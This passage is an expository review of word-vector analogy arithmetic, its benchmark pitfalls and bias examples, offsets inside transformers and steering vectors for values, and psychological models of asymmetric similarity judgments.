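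The same thing happens across the standard benchmark, the Google analogy test, which has 19,544 questions about relations such as capital cities, plurals and comparatives. *Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) reran the test without step 4, using vectors from the program word2vec. *The word analogy testing caveat* (Schluter, 2018) did the same with vectors from a similar program, GloVe. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. 3CosMul is a variant that multiplies and divides the three similarities instead of adding and subtracting them.

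| Vectors and method | Inputs discarded | Inputs allowed |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec, 3CosAdd (Nissim and colleagues) | 74 | 21 |
| word2vec, 3CosMul (Nissim and colleagues) | 75 | 47 |
| GloVe, 300 numbers per word, 3CosAdd (Schluter) | 72 | 19 |
| GloVe, 50 numbers per word, 3CosAdd (Schluter) | 46 | 30 |

Excluding the input words from the possible answers even changes which vectors score better. The longer GloVe vectors beat the shorter ones by 26 points when the inputs are excluded, as is usual, but lose by 11 when they are allowed.

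In Schluter's tests, when the procedure wrongly returned an input word, 99 per cent of the time that word was c, the word paired with the correct answer, as king is paired with queen. This happens when b − a is too short to move the result away from c.

Step 4 is based on traditional definitions of analogy, which require four different terms, but it also rules out some correct answers. For example, snow is to white as sugar is to white, and a procedure that has discarded *white* can't return it.

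### Words that were close already

Tal Linzen noticed the problem in 2016. When the input words were allowed as answers, accuracy fell to zero in nine categories of the Google analogy test. For plurals, returning the nearest neighbour of the singular noun gave the right answer 70 per cent of the time, and the full arithmetic improved on this by only 10 per cent.

Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, extended the diagnosis to a harder benchmark, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS). It has 98,000 questions, built from 50 word pairs for each of 40 relations. When the input words were allowed as answers, the most common result was again c, the word to which the procedure had added the offset. When they were excluded, accuracy fell as the distance between c and the correct answer grew. The correct answer was among the ten nearest neighbours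 of c in nearly 40 per cent of the questions that succeeded, but outside the nearest 90 in more than 40 per cent of the low-accuracy questions.

Pictures of parallel arrows are poor evidence too. To draw them, researchers usually reduce hundreds of dimensions to two with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. Schluter points out that if they apply it only to countries and capitals, for example, and each group forms a cluster, the main direction will run from one cluster to the other. Lines from countries to capitals will then look roughly parallel even if each country is linked to the wrong capital.

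None of this shows that the vectors lack the information. Aleksandr Drozd and colleagues trained a classifier on examples and recovered some of the relations that 3CosAdd missed. In 2020, Louis Fournier and colleagues compared the offsets directly, without looking for a nearest word. According to the summary in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (Fournier and Dunbar, 2021), offsets for the same relation are closer to perpendicular than to parallel, but they point the same way more than chance would predict. So the regularity exists, although it is much weaker than a score of 74 per cent suggests.

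### Doctors, nurses and the choice of examples

Excluding the input words from the possible answers does the most harm when the answer carries a judgement about people. "Man is to doctor as woman is to nurse" became a standard illustration of sexism in word vectors, but the usual code could not have returned *doctor*, because *doctor* was an input. When Nissim and colleagues allowed input words as answers, "man is to doctor as woman is to" returned *doctor*, and "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" returned *computer programmer* instead of the famous *homemaker*.

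These results do not show that the vectors are unbiased. If the difference between the vectors for *man* and *woman* is small, adding it to *doctor* will give a point whose nearest word is still *doctor*, whatever prejudice that difference contains. Nissim and colleagues accept that word vectors encode human biases and argue only that analogies are a bad way to measure them.

Minor settings also affect the answer. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues designed another formula for finding biased pairs, which limits how far apart the words in a pair can be. With their limit of 1.0 and the 50,000 most frequent words, it completes the doctor analogy with *midwife*. A limit of 0.9 gives *nurse*, 0.8 gives *doctors*, and a vocabulary of 100,000 words gives *gynecologist*. It isn't clear which relation the analogy is about, since a gynecologist is a doctor whose patients are women.

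Nissim and colleagues then audited the analogies in a 2019 paper on bias by Thomas Manzini and colleagues, examples from which had featured in the opening speech of a major conference. In the first of the paper's three versions, Manzini and colleagues had accidentally entered their queries the wrong way round. They reported "black is to criminal as Caucasian is to police", but they had actually found "Caucasian is to criminal as black is to police". The reversed query had still produced an example that seemed to confirm the expected prejudice.

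The two later versions corrected the mistake and gave six analogies each. Nissim and colleagues looked up the rank of each published answer, averaged over the paper's five sets of vectors. In the second version, all six answers ranked in the top ten, but for three of the analogies Manzini and colleagues had chosen a lower-ranked answer over the top one. In the third, the answer to "black is to homeless as Caucasian is to", *servicemen*, ranked about 212th, and the answer to "Christian is to familial as Muslim is to", *warzone*, ranked about 7,172nd. Manzini and colleagues did not make clear which formula they had used, so a difference in method may explain some of these ranks. But Nissim and colleagues tried three formulas, and with each one, four of the third version's six answers fell outside the top ten.

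Anyone who reads far enough down such a ranking can find support for almost any claim about a group of people. The temptation to do this is greater with value-laden words than with capital cities, because analogies between value-laden words often have no agreed answer to check against. For example, "brave is to reckless as generous is to" has several defensible completions, so a researcher who picks one from a list is partly reporting a personal opinion.

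### Which relations are linear

Word analogies work best for some grammatical relations. On BATS, Rogers and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.59 for inflection (*student* and *students*), 0.26 for encyclopedic facts (*Athens* and *Greece*) and 0.08 for derivation (*home* and *homeless*). Synonyms and opposites are especially difficult.

In *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026) test whether relations are linear without searching for a nearest word. They extended the 40 BATS relations to 100 pairs each and took vectors from GloVe and from two language models, RoBERTa and ModernBERT. They call a relation linear if there are two matrices L and R such that Le₁ + Re₂ = 0 for the vectors e₁ and e₂ of every related pair and of no unrelated pair. The error measures how far Le₁ + Re₂ remains from zero for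 related pairs when the matrices must keep it at least 1 away from zero for every unrelated pair.

| Type of relation | GloVe | RoBERTa | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Derivation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Encyclopedic | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Lexicographic (synonyms, opposites, parts and wholes) | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

The zeros are weak evidence, because two GloVe vectors together contain 600 numbers and the derivational relations have at most 202 pairs. With so few pairs, some choice of L and R will usually send them all to zero, whatever the vectors contain. Testing the matrices on new pairs would show whether they had captured the relation, but Nedumpozhimana and colleagues report no such test.

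The large errors partly reflect the logic of the relations. Take "is an opposite of" as it applies to virtues and vices. Courage has two opposites, cowardice and recklessness, and recklessness is also an opposite of caution. If the relation is linear, then

L·courage + R·cowardice = 0

L·courage + R·recklessness = 0

L·caution + R·recklessness = 0.

The first two lines imply that R·cowardice = R·recklessness, and the third then gives L·caution + R·cowardice = 0. Cowardice would then have to be an opposite of caution, which it isn't, so no word vectors could make this relation linear. Nedumpozhimana and colleagues likewise found the largest errors for relations in which one word has several partners. The error for parts and wholes was above 1 in all three sets of vectors, compared with about 0.33 for opposites that mostly come in single pairs.

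A relation can also be linear in this sense without having a constant offset. A constant offset v satisfies the definition if R = −L and L sends v to zero, but many other arrangements satisfy it too. Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, show that the distinction matters in practice. They used BATS pairs in prompts for the language model GPT-J and tried to predict the model's final activation for the second word from a middle-layer activation s for the first. They compared multiplying by a matrix (Ws), adding a vector (s + b), and doing both. They derived W and b from eight example pairs and tested them on other pairs.

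For grammatical relations, addition alone failed to reproduce GPT-J's output, while multiplication alone reproduced it 90 per cent of the time and the two combined 95 per cent. For other relations, the figures were 40 per cent for multiplication and 61 per cent for the combination. When Xia and Kalita tested the typical colours of things in several languages on Llama-7B, addition alone (45 per cent) did better than multiplication alone (19 per cent). These figures describe how a model gets from one layer to another, so they don't contradict the results for word vectors. But in GPT-J, a fixed offset cannot reproduce the grammatical relations that look most linear.

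### Why offsets arise

Programs such as word2vec place words near each other if they occur in similar contexts, which doesn't require analogous pairs of words to form parallelograms. In Schluter's example, one could swap the vectors for *Dane* and *Frenchman*, which are close together, and leave *Danish* and *French* where they are. The overall pattern of similarity would hardly change, but the offset from *Dane* to *Danish* would no longer match the offsets between other peoples and their languages.

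Most explanations start from ratios. Suppose that for any context word x, such as *dress* or *throne*,

p(x | king) / p(x | queen) ≈ p(x | man) / p(x | woman),

where p(x | king) is the probability of finding x near *king*. Taking logarithms turns equal ratios into equal differences. Since word vectors approximately encode the logarithms of how often words occur together, relative to chance, king minus queen should then be close to man minus woman.

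Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, explain when the ratios will be equal. They describe each word by a list of attributes with the values +1 or −1, such as royal or not royal and feminine or masculine. Each attribute multiplies the probability that two words occur together by its own factor, independently of the others. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum with one term per attribute. Changing one attribute then adds the same vector whatever the word's other attributes are, so the parallelogram rule holds exactly.

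In simulations with this model, analogies still worked after random noise was added and after 85 per cent of the vocabulary was removed. The theory also explains why, in real text, analogies between masculine and feminine words still work after researchers delete every passage in which the two words of a pair, such as *king* and *queen*, occur together. Korchinski and colleagues took the attribute lists from psychological research on how people describe words by their features. Tversky's contrast model also starts from features, so treating concepts as sets of features does not by itself rule out vector offsets.

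Korchinski and colleagues acknowledge that real words don't fit their model neatly. *Bank* has several meanings, and some attributes apply only to words that already have another. For value-laden concepts, the most doubtful assumption is that attributes are independent. Changing *kind* to *cruel* would have to have the same effect on which words appear nearby, whether the word describes a parent, a law or a joke.

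Other theories have fared worse. One assumes that word vectors spread out evenly in all directions, which Korchinski and colleagues reject because the statistics of real text vary much more along some directions than others. Another, by Carl Allen and Timothy Hospedales, explains the analogy by paraphrase, so that *king* and *woman* together should occur in the same contexts as *man* and *queen* together. Fournier and Dunbar tested this on 100 million characters of Wikipedia. Only 16 per cent of the word combinations that the theory needs for BATS occurred within five words of each other, yet vectors trained on the same text completed analogies about as well as usual. Where a comparison was possible, they ranked 100 million word pairs by how closely their contexts matched, and the supposed paraphrase typically ranked millions of places down.

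### Arithmetic inside transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, don't keep one fixed vector per word as word2vec and GloVe do. But their layers add vectors, so a model might itself use offsets to get from one word to another. An early study, *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023), found an example in GPT-2 Medium. When the model had to name the capital of Poland, its provisional answer changed from *Poland* to *Warsaw* at layer 19, where a small network added its output to the activation.

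Merullo and colleagues saved that output vector and inserted it while the model processed repeated nonsense such as "table mug free China". The prompt contained no hint about capital cities, but *Beijing* became the model's top prediction. Across all countries, the right capital rose from about 10th place to 3rd on average and came first 21.3 per cent of the time. A vector for capital letters put the right answer first 53.5 per cent of the time, and one for the past tense did so 7.8 per cent of the time. Merullo and colleagues found this mechanism only for one-to-one relations, which fits the algebra for courage and caution.

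*Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified transformer trained on questions and answers can learn to recall facts by adding a vector for the task to one for the query. The proof requires the vectors for different concepts to be at right angles, an assumption that is hard to defend for values that depend on one another. Bu and colleagues limit their claim to some factual tasks with one-token answers.

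An activation also contains much besides meaning, such as a word's spelling. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, filtered this out in Llama-2-7B using attention heads, which move information between tokens. Earlier work had identified some heads that copy a word's meaning and others that copy its exact form. Feucht and colleagues added up the weight matrices of the 80 strongest meaning-copying heads and multiplied each activation by the result before doing the arithmetic. This raised accuracy on analogies such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing from 47 to 80 per cent. The form-copying heads did better on grammatical analogies such as coding − code + dance = dancing.

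Feucht and colleagues kept the input words among the possible answers, so step 4 did not inflate their results. But they considered only the words in each task, a much smaller set than a full vocabulary, so their 80 per cent isn't comparable with the 21 per cent for word2vec. The increase from 47 to 80 per cent is more informative because it suggests that a consistent offset can exist in one part of the activation space and be hard to see in the whole space.

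Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, move from words to sentences. In their tests, "the doctor will see the chef" minus "the doctor will help the student" plus "the lawyer will help the student" should give "the lawyer will see the chef". They explain such analogies by treating a sentence's activation as a sum of parts, each of which combines a word's vector f with a vector r for its role. Replacing the doctor with the lawyer as subject then changes the activation by

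W vec((f_lawyer − f_doctor) ⊗ r_subject),

where ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, vec lists the products as one long vector, and the matrix W maps that vector into activation space. The rest of the sentence does not appear in the formula, so the offset is the same in every sentence. Offsets for matching replacements had an average cosine of 0.89 in ModernBERT. In three large language models, including Qwen3-8B, the formula accounted for 64 to 74 per cent of the variation in activations.

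These sentences resemble the contrast pairs that researchers use for steering, but they all have the same simple structure. The formula also implies that replacing the doctor as object gives a different offset from replacing the doctor as subject. If the same is true of moral concepts, the offset for loyalty could depend on whether the text describes a soldier's loyalty to an army or an army's loyalty to a soldier.

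### Moral words and steering

None of these studies tests moral terms as a group. Pairs such as *fair* and *unfair* may occur among the negated adjectives in the Google test or BATS, but no one reports separate results for them. The closest tasks, from Feucht and colleagues, involve antonyms and judging whether a film review is positive.

Feucht and colleagues explain why "opposite of" can't follow the parallelogram rule. If the same offset leads from *kind* to *cruel* and from *cruel* to *kind*, then cruel − kind = kind − cruel, which is possible only if the two words have the same vector. This problem doesn't arise when every pair is ordered the same way, for example from the bad term to the good one. Contrast pairs for steering are ordered this way, so poor scores on opposites are weak evidence against a direction from cruelty to kindness.

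Steering also avoids some of the other difficulties. Adding a vector changes the probabilities of many possible next words, and there is no need to find the nearest word or discard the input words. Merullo's vector for capitals failed as an analogy in almost four out of five cases because the right city did not rank first. But raising the right city from 10th place to 3rd still changes the model's output substantially, and a steering vector that did as much for considerate answers would be useful.

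The length of the offset also matters less, because a researcher can scale it. In the king and queen example, woman minus man pointed in the right direction but was too short, and adding 4 times that offset to king would have given exactly queen.

Steering vectors also usually average the offsets of many pairs, whereas 3CosAdd uses the offset of one. Suppose the offsets for different pairs have a cosine of only 0.2 with each other, because each consists of a shared part and an unrelated remainder. A single offset then has a cosine of 0.45 with the shared direction, but the mean of 100 offsets has a cosine of 0.98. Averaging can therefore produce an accurate steering vector from weakly parallel offsets, provided the remainders are unrelated and cancel out.

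## How human analogies depart from the parallelogram rule

The parallelogram rule began as a theory about people, forty years before word2vec. Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973), in *A Model for Analogical Reasoning*, proposed that people store concepts as points in a space. To complete "A is to B as C is to ___", they look for the concept nearest to the ideal point

I = C + B − A.

If people reason by the parallelogram rule, offsets between concepts have psychological meaning, and steering with them resembles something people already do. Later experiments found that the rule fits some relations much better than others, and that a pair of words doesn't have one fixed relation for an offset to capture.

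### The original model

Rumelhart and Abrahamson used a space built by the psychologist Nancy Henley. She had asked people how different 30 common mammals were from one another and used the ratings to place the mammals along three dimensions, roughly size, ferocity and humanness. Rumelhart and Abrahamson gave 35 students problems such as "rat is to pig as goat is to ___" with four possible answers. The answer nearest to the point that completes the parallelogram received 70.9 per cent of first choices, and the farthest received about 4 per cent.

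If answers depend only on the ideal point, two problems that share one should get the same answers. "Gorilla is to deer as bear is to ___" and "beaver is to sheep as dog is to ___" share an ideal point in Henley's space. Across twelve such pairs, the answers differed by more than chance would explain (p < .001). Rumelhart and Abrahamson still considered the rule a good first approximation, because a few problems caused most of the discrepancy. Without the two worst cases, the evidence for a discrepancy was weaker (p ≈ .06).

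In a third experiment, 25 students learned about three imaginary animals only through analogies. The students then rated how different each one was from the real mammals, and these ratings correlated at 0.90 to 0.95 with the distances in the space.

Mammals suit the model because they all have a size and a degree of ferocity. Rumelhart and Abrahamson acknowledged that the word *animal* has no obvious place in the same space, and that their model was not fully general. Larkey and Love (2003) describe a related problem. A car and a motorcycle differ in their number of wheels, which subtraction can express, but they also differ because the car has a seat belt and the motorcycle has no corresponding part.

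### Rating relations directly

Relational similarity is how alike the relation within one pair is to the relation within another. Under the parallelogram rule, the relation of A to B is the offset r₁ = B − A, and that of C to D is r₂ = D − C. The usual measure of their similarity is the cosine

cos(r₁, r₂) = (r₁ · r₂) / (‖r₁‖ ‖r₂‖).

Swapping r₁ and r₂ changes neither the numerator nor the denominator, so a model with fixed word vectors must predict the same rating for both orders.

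Dawn Chen, Joshua Peterson and Thomas Griffiths tested the rule on ten types of relation in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*. In the first of three experiments, 665 people rated the similarity of relations in more than 5,000 comparisons between word pairs, from 1 (extremely different) to 7 (extremely similar). Chen and colleagues then checked how well the offsets in word2vec and GloVe predicted the ratings.

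Cosine did best on relations such as *farmer* to *tractor*, where someone uses an instrument. It failed completely on similarity (*car* and *auto*), contrast (*old* and *young*) and non-attributes (*fire* and *cold*, where the second word names a quality the first thing lacks). Straight-line distance between the offsets, which also accounts for their lengths, did better on contrast and non-attributes, but it still did worse on these two than on most other relations.

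The failure on synonyms is unsurprising, because their offsets are alike in being short, and cosine ignores length. The rule probably fails on contrast for a different reason. People can reasonably call the relations between *old* and *young*, *happy* and *sad*, and *smooth* and *rough* alike, because each pair is a pair of opposites. But the offsets reflect age, mood and texture, and if those qualities lie at right angles in the space, the cosines between the offsets are zero.

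In 2020, Peterson, Chen and Griffiths republished the same three experiments in *Parallelograms revisited*, adding new analyses and a study of how people complete analogies. They found that disagreement among raters did not explain why some relations fitted the parallelogram rule worse than others. The word vectors could be flawed, or people could compare different relations in different ways.

### The effect of order

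The second experiment tested symmetry. Chen and colleagues drew 500 comparisons at random from a large collection of word pairs and showed each in both orders, to different people. Participants saw the first pair alone and thought about how its words were related, then saw the second pair and rated how similar the two relations were. About 50 people rated each comparison in each order.

The order made a statistically significant difference in 77 comparisons, whereas chance would produce about 25. The 2020 analysis of the same data counts 75 and lists them all, including these four:

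| First pair and second pair | Rating in this order | Rating in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| angry : smile, exhausted : run | 4.76 | 2.36 |
| hairdresser : comb, pitcher : baseball | 6.10 | 4.84 |
| narrative : epilogue, animal : pig | 2.80 | 3.84 |
| bigot : hateful, pillow : soft | 5.08 | 5.84 |

To explain the largest difference, Chen and colleagues propose that people infer a relation from the first pair, then check whether the second pair has it too. Someone who starts with *angry* and *smile* may think that an angry person doesn't want to smile, and an exhausted person likewise doesn't want to run. Someone who starts with *exhausted* and *run* may think that running makes a person exhausted, but smiling doesn't make anyone angry. Tversky's explanation for countries relied instead on one country being more prominent than the other.

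The excess over chance is about 50 comparisons, or one in ten. The comparisons were a random sample, so this gives some idea of how common order effects are, although smaller ones could easily have been missed. Among the 75 listed comparisons, the median difference is 0.9 points on the seven-point scale. That is probably too high, because the list includes only statistically significant differences, and about a third of them may be due to chance. The comparison with *bigot* and *hateful*, one of the few that involve a moral judgement, is among the weaker results.

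### The effect of company

For the third experiment, on the triangle inequality, Chen and colleagues wrote twelve sets of three word pairs. In one set, *nurse* and *patient* are related like *mother* and *baby*, because one person cares for the other. *Mother* and *baby* are also related like *frog* and *tadpole*, because one is the adult form of the other. But *nurse* and *patient* have little in common with *frog* and *tadpole*.

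Sixty people rated how good the analogies were, again from 1 to 7. Over the twelve sets, analogies between the first and second pairs averaged 5.44, those between the second and third 5.43, and those between the first and third 2.99. The cosines from word2vec and GloVe did not differ reliably across the three kinds of analogy.

As with Tversky's example of Jamaica, Cuba and Russia, low ratings don't strictly violate the triangle inequality until someone decides how to convert them into distances. Peterson and colleagues rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and assumed that similarity s falls exponentially with distance d, so that s = e^(−d). Adding distances then corresponds to multiplying similarities, and the triangle inequality becomes

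s(x, z) ≥ s(x, y) × s(y, z).

The nurse, mother and frog analogies received ratings of 5.55, 6.35 and 2.45, which become 0.76, 0.89 and 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. The triangle inequality requires the third value to be at least the product of the first two, which is 0.68, so these ratings clearly violate it. Eleven of the twelve sets of analogies violated it, nine of them reliably. The test assumes that a perfect rating means a distance of zero. Without that assumption, adding a constant to every distance could still make the ratings satisfy the inequality.

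Giving each word pair a single offset causes trouble when a pair has more than one relation. Let the horizontal axis stand for caring and the vertical axis for being an adult form. *Nurse* and *patient* then have the offset (1, 0), *frog* and *tadpole* have (0, 1), and *mother* and *baby*, which have both relations, have (1, 1). *Mother* and *baby* form a good analogy with each of the other pairs, but the cosine is only 0.71. The other two pairs form a bad analogy with each other, and their cosine is 0. If people consider only caring when they compare the mother with the nurse, and only adulthood when they compare her with the frog, both good analogies can be perfect while the bad one stays at 0. No single offset for *mother* and *baby* can produce that result, because it would have to be parallel to two perpendicular offsets.

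Chen and colleagues chose the twelve sets because they expected them to violate the triangle inequality. The results therefore show that violations exist, but not how common they are among analogies in general.

### Producing analogies and judging them

Peterson and colleagues also asked people to complete more than 800 analogies, collecting about 30 answers to each. They ranked the whole vocabulary by closeness to the ideal point and again by closeness to C alone. Among the human answers that the two methods ranked differently, closeness to C gave the better rank to 57 per cent with GloVe and 54 per cent with word2vec. The methods did about equally well on the most popular answer to each question. Word vectors therefore predicted human answers well, but mostly because they capture which words are similar, as in the tests on computers.

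People may recognise better analogies than they produce. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026), Liu, Marjieh, Griffiths and colleagues gave the same problems to six language models and had people rate 4,048 of the completed analogies. Closeness to C still predicted the full range of answers better than the parallelogram rule did. But when a model's answers and people's answers to the same problem differed in quality, the higher-rated answers tended to fit the parallelogram better and did not tend to be closer to C.

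This supports the rule, but only modestly. Across all the rated analogies, the correlation between parallelogram fit and ratings was 0.19, so fit accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation. Pairs with several relations again caused disagreement. For "diary is to person as biography is to ___", people answered *author*, the person who writes it, while the models gave *subject*, the person it is about. Both answers are valid, and the offset from *diary* to *person* is the same for both.

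### Opposites among values

Vectors for values are usually based on a contrast, such as *kind* versus *cruel*, and Chen and colleagues found that contrast is one of the relations word offsets capture worst. But they tested whether offsets capture opposition in general, while a vector for kindness has to capture only one opposition.

There is good evidence that no single direction represents opposition in general. *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections* (Luisto, 2026) reviews earlier work that reached this conclusion and reports tests on five sets of vectors. When no word appeared in both the training and test pairs, a linear classifier distinguished opposites from synonyms with 47 to 52 per cent accuracy, about the same as guessing. A small neural network reached 64 to 85 per cent, so the vectors do contain information about opposition, but not along one direction.

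Offsets such as *kind* minus *cruel* and *gentle* minus *harsh* need only point in roughly the same direction to steer a model towards kindness. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) averaged ten such offsets for each of 28 scales, including kind–cruel. Using Gemma 3 models' token vectors from before the first layer, they measured where 301 words fell along each averaged direction. Depending on the scale, these positions correlated at 0.3 to 0.7 with Americans' ratings of the same words. Averaging therefore gives a usable direction for particular oppositions, even though there is no such direction for contrast in general.

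Those vectors, like the ones from word2vec and GloVe, are fixed for each token, whereas researchers usually steer activations in the middle layers. Applying the word-vector results to steering is therefore an inference. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) makes that inference more plausible for directions averaged over pairs of opposites. In middle layers of two Llama models, directions for 32 scales correlated with human ratings, with coefficients from just over 0.3 to over 0.8. But when Liu and colleagues measured parallelogram fit in the activations of four language models, it predicted people's ratings of analogies at most half as well as fit in GloVe did. The two results are compatible, because an average over ten pairs can be accurate even when single offsets are not.

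Kozlowski and Boutyline also found that directions for different scales overlap, and that the largest component they share is good versus bad. When they added one scale's vector to a word's activations, the model's ratings of that word on other scales also changed, roughly in proportion to the cosine between the two scales' vectors. Adding a vector for kindness would therefore probably make a model rate things as better in general, as well as kinder.

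The choice of contrast pairs affects how large this general component is. In the experiments on analogy, the other pair people saw led them to settle on one relation between *mother* and *baby*. Averaging has a similar effect because it mainly keeps what the pairs share. If a researcher averages *kind* and *cruel* with *gentle* and *harsh*, the result should mostly concern how people treat others. If the other pairs are instead *honest* and *deceitful* or *brave* and *cowardly*, the pairs share little except that one word in each praises and the other blames.

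## Whether asymmetric judgments rule out vector representations

People's similarity judgments can be asymmetric even when concepts are ordinary vectors, if the process that compares two concepts treats the first differently from the second. The argument against steering assumes that people judge similarity by the distance between stored concepts.

Medin and colleagues point out that psychologists use "similarity" for direct judgments, for indirect measures such as how often people confuse two items, and for a theoretical construct. Tversky's evidence consists of judgments and confusions, so using it to test a claim about the construct, such as how the mind stores concepts, requires a theory of how people compare things.

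### A symmetric similarity plus a bias

One such theory gives each item a bias. Eric Holman proposed it in 1979 and Robert Nosofsky reviewed it in 1991. Johannesson (1997), in *Modelling Asymmetric Similarity with Prominence*, writes the judged similarity of i to j as

p(i,j) = F[s(i,j) + r(i) + c(j)].

Here s is a symmetric similarity, such as one that falls with distance. The bias r(i) depends only on the first item, and the bias c(j) depends only on the second. F is any increasing function, so it can change the scale of the judgments but not their order.

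Suppose North Korea is at (0, 0) and China is at (3, 4), so they are 5 apart. Let s be 10 minus the distance, let c be 2 for China and 0.5 for North Korea, and leave out r and F. The similarity of North Korea to China is then 5 + 2 = 7, and the similarity of China to North Korea is 5 + 0.5 = 5.5, although the distance is the same in both directions.

Even Tversky's contrast model can take this form, provided that the salience of a set of features is the sum of the salience of its members. In the earlier example, North Korea and China had 16 features between them. We can describe each country by a vector of 16 numbers, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for each it lacks. If a is North Korea's vector and b is China's, the dot product a·b counts the 5 shared features, a·a counts North Korea's 8 and b·b counts China's 13. The contrast model becomes

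s(a,b) = (θ + α + β) a·b − α a·a − β b·b.

With the same weights, North Korea's similarity to China is 2 × 5 − 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 13 = 1.0, and China's similarity to North Korea is 2 × 5 − 0.8 × 13 − 0.2 × 8 = −2.0, which match the earlier scores. The best-known alternative to geometric models can therefore be computed from vectors, using a symmetric dot product and a bias for each country.

Johannesson tested a version in which the symmetric similarity is multiplied by the second item's prominence and divided by the first's. Six people rated all 72 ordered pairs of nine countries. A symmetric model that predicted the average of the two orders was off by 15.4 per cent on average, and adding one prominence value per country reduced the error to 4.3 per cent. Five of the six raters were Johannesson's colleagues, and he measured the errors on the same ratings he used to fit the model, so the result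 shows only that a bias can describe such data.

An experiment with colours gives a better reason to believe in biases. In *Rating the similarity of simple perceptual stimuli*, participants rated pairs of colour patches before and after an irrelevant task that showed some colours ten times as often as others. Their ratings became more asymmetric. A bias that grows with exposure is a natural explanation, since repetition doesn't give a colour new features. Tversky could reply that familiarity makes the existing features more salient. Bowdle and Medin ran two experiments in *Reference-point Reasoning and Comparison Asymmetries*, and neither confirmed that asymmetries come from weighting distinctive features unequally. They attribute the asymmetries partly to certain items serving as reference points for less prominent ones.

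### Crowded neighbourhoods

In 1978 Carol Krumhansl proposed that dissimilarity also depends on how many other items are nearby, perhaps because people make finer distinctions in crowded regions. The formula is

d′(x,y) = d(x,y) + aD(x) + bD(y),

where d is an ordinary distance, D is the density of items around a point, and a and b are positive weights. Like the contrast model, this one produces asymmetry if people pay more attention to the first item, so that a is larger than b. Suppose China and North Korea are 4 apart, with a density of 6 around China and 2 around North Korea, and let a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. The dissimilarity of North Korea to China is 4 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 5.2, and that of China to North Korea is 4 + 1.8 + 0.2 = 6.0.

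Krumhansl's evidence came from reanalysing older data, including the Morse code confusions. Corter (1987), in *Similarity, Confusability, and the Density Hypothesis*, objected that many of these analyses had estimated density from the same similarity data that density was meant to explain. Items in dense regions also differ from other items in ways besides density. In one study of digits, for example, density correlated at 0.77 with the number of features a pair shared.

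Corter tested Krumhansl's density hypothesis directly by varying how many close neighbors a figure had. Two groups of students rated the similarity of the same nine ellipses, but each group also saw three near-copies of one ellipse, a different one for each group. If Krumhansl was right, the copied ellipse should have seemed less similar to the other originals. The ratings did not show this effect for ellipses, schematic faces or letter-like figures. Each of the three experiments had about 50 students, and the small differences in all three were opposite to the prediction. Adding near-copies also did not reliably change how often people mistook two briefly flashed figures for the same one.

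Crowding did have an effect when people had to identify a single letter. Adding F and P to the possible answers made people less likely to answer E, whichever letter they had seen. Corter concludes that density affects which answer people choose but has little effect on perceived similarity. Sweden may have lost votes for a similar reason when Norway was added to the list of possible matches for Austria.

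Density therefore probably doesn't explain why similarity ratings are asymmetric. The bias model is better supported, and one workable model is enough to show that asymmetric judgments don't rule out representing concepts as points in a space.

### Weights that change with the comparison

Cuba resembles Jamaica in geography and Russia in politics, so a natural explanation for Tversky's triangle is that people change the weight they give to each dimension. Suppose each country has a coordinate for geography and one for politics: Jamaica (0, 0), Cuba (1, 10) and Russia (10, 9). The judged distance between two countries is then the weighted sum of their differences on the two dimensions.

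| Pair | Geography only | Politics only | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamaica and Cuba | 1 | 10 | 5.5 |
| Cuba and Russia | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Jamaica and Russia | 10 | 9 | 9.5 |

The distances in every column satisfy the triangle inequality. But if people compare Jamaica with Cuba on geography and Cuba with Russia on politics, both distances are 1, while Jamaica and Russia are at least 9 apart however people divide the weight between the two dimensions. Because 9 is more than 1 + 1, these judgments violate the inequality even though the countries' coordinates stay the same.

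Changing weights can also explain asymmetry if they depend on which country is named first. Uprety, Liu and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models* that people who read "North Korea" first think of its political system and location, while people who read "China" first think of size and economy. Suppose the two countries differ by 1 in politics and by 9 in size. If politics gets a weight of 0.9 and size 0.1 when North Korea comes first, the distance is 1.8. If both get a weight of 0.5 when China comes first, the distance is 5.

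Psychologists who study categorization have used such attention weights since the 1980s. Different judges may also weight the same items differently. In some examples from *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025), people matched *cat* with the associated word *meow*, while language models matched it with *rat*, another animal. These examples are too few to establish a general difference between people and models.

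### Comparisons that are asymmetric by construction

Transformers routinely compare vectors in a way that depends on order. In an attention step, the model multiplies one token's vector a by a matrix W_Q to get a query and another token's vector b by a matrix W_K to get a key. The dot product of query and key determines how much information passes from the second token to the first. Written out, this score is

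aᵀMb, with M = W_QᵀW_K.

Yao and colleagues note that this product is what matters to the model's computation. In models that encode position by rotating queries and keys, there is a different M for each distance between the tokens. Nothing requires M to be symmetric. Suppose its rows are (1, 1) and (0, 1), and let a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1). Then

Mb = (1, 1), so aᵀMb = 1

Ma = (1, 0), so bᵀMa = 0.

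So a standard transformer can compare two vectors asymmetrically without the special layers that some researchers have designed to compute Tversky's model.

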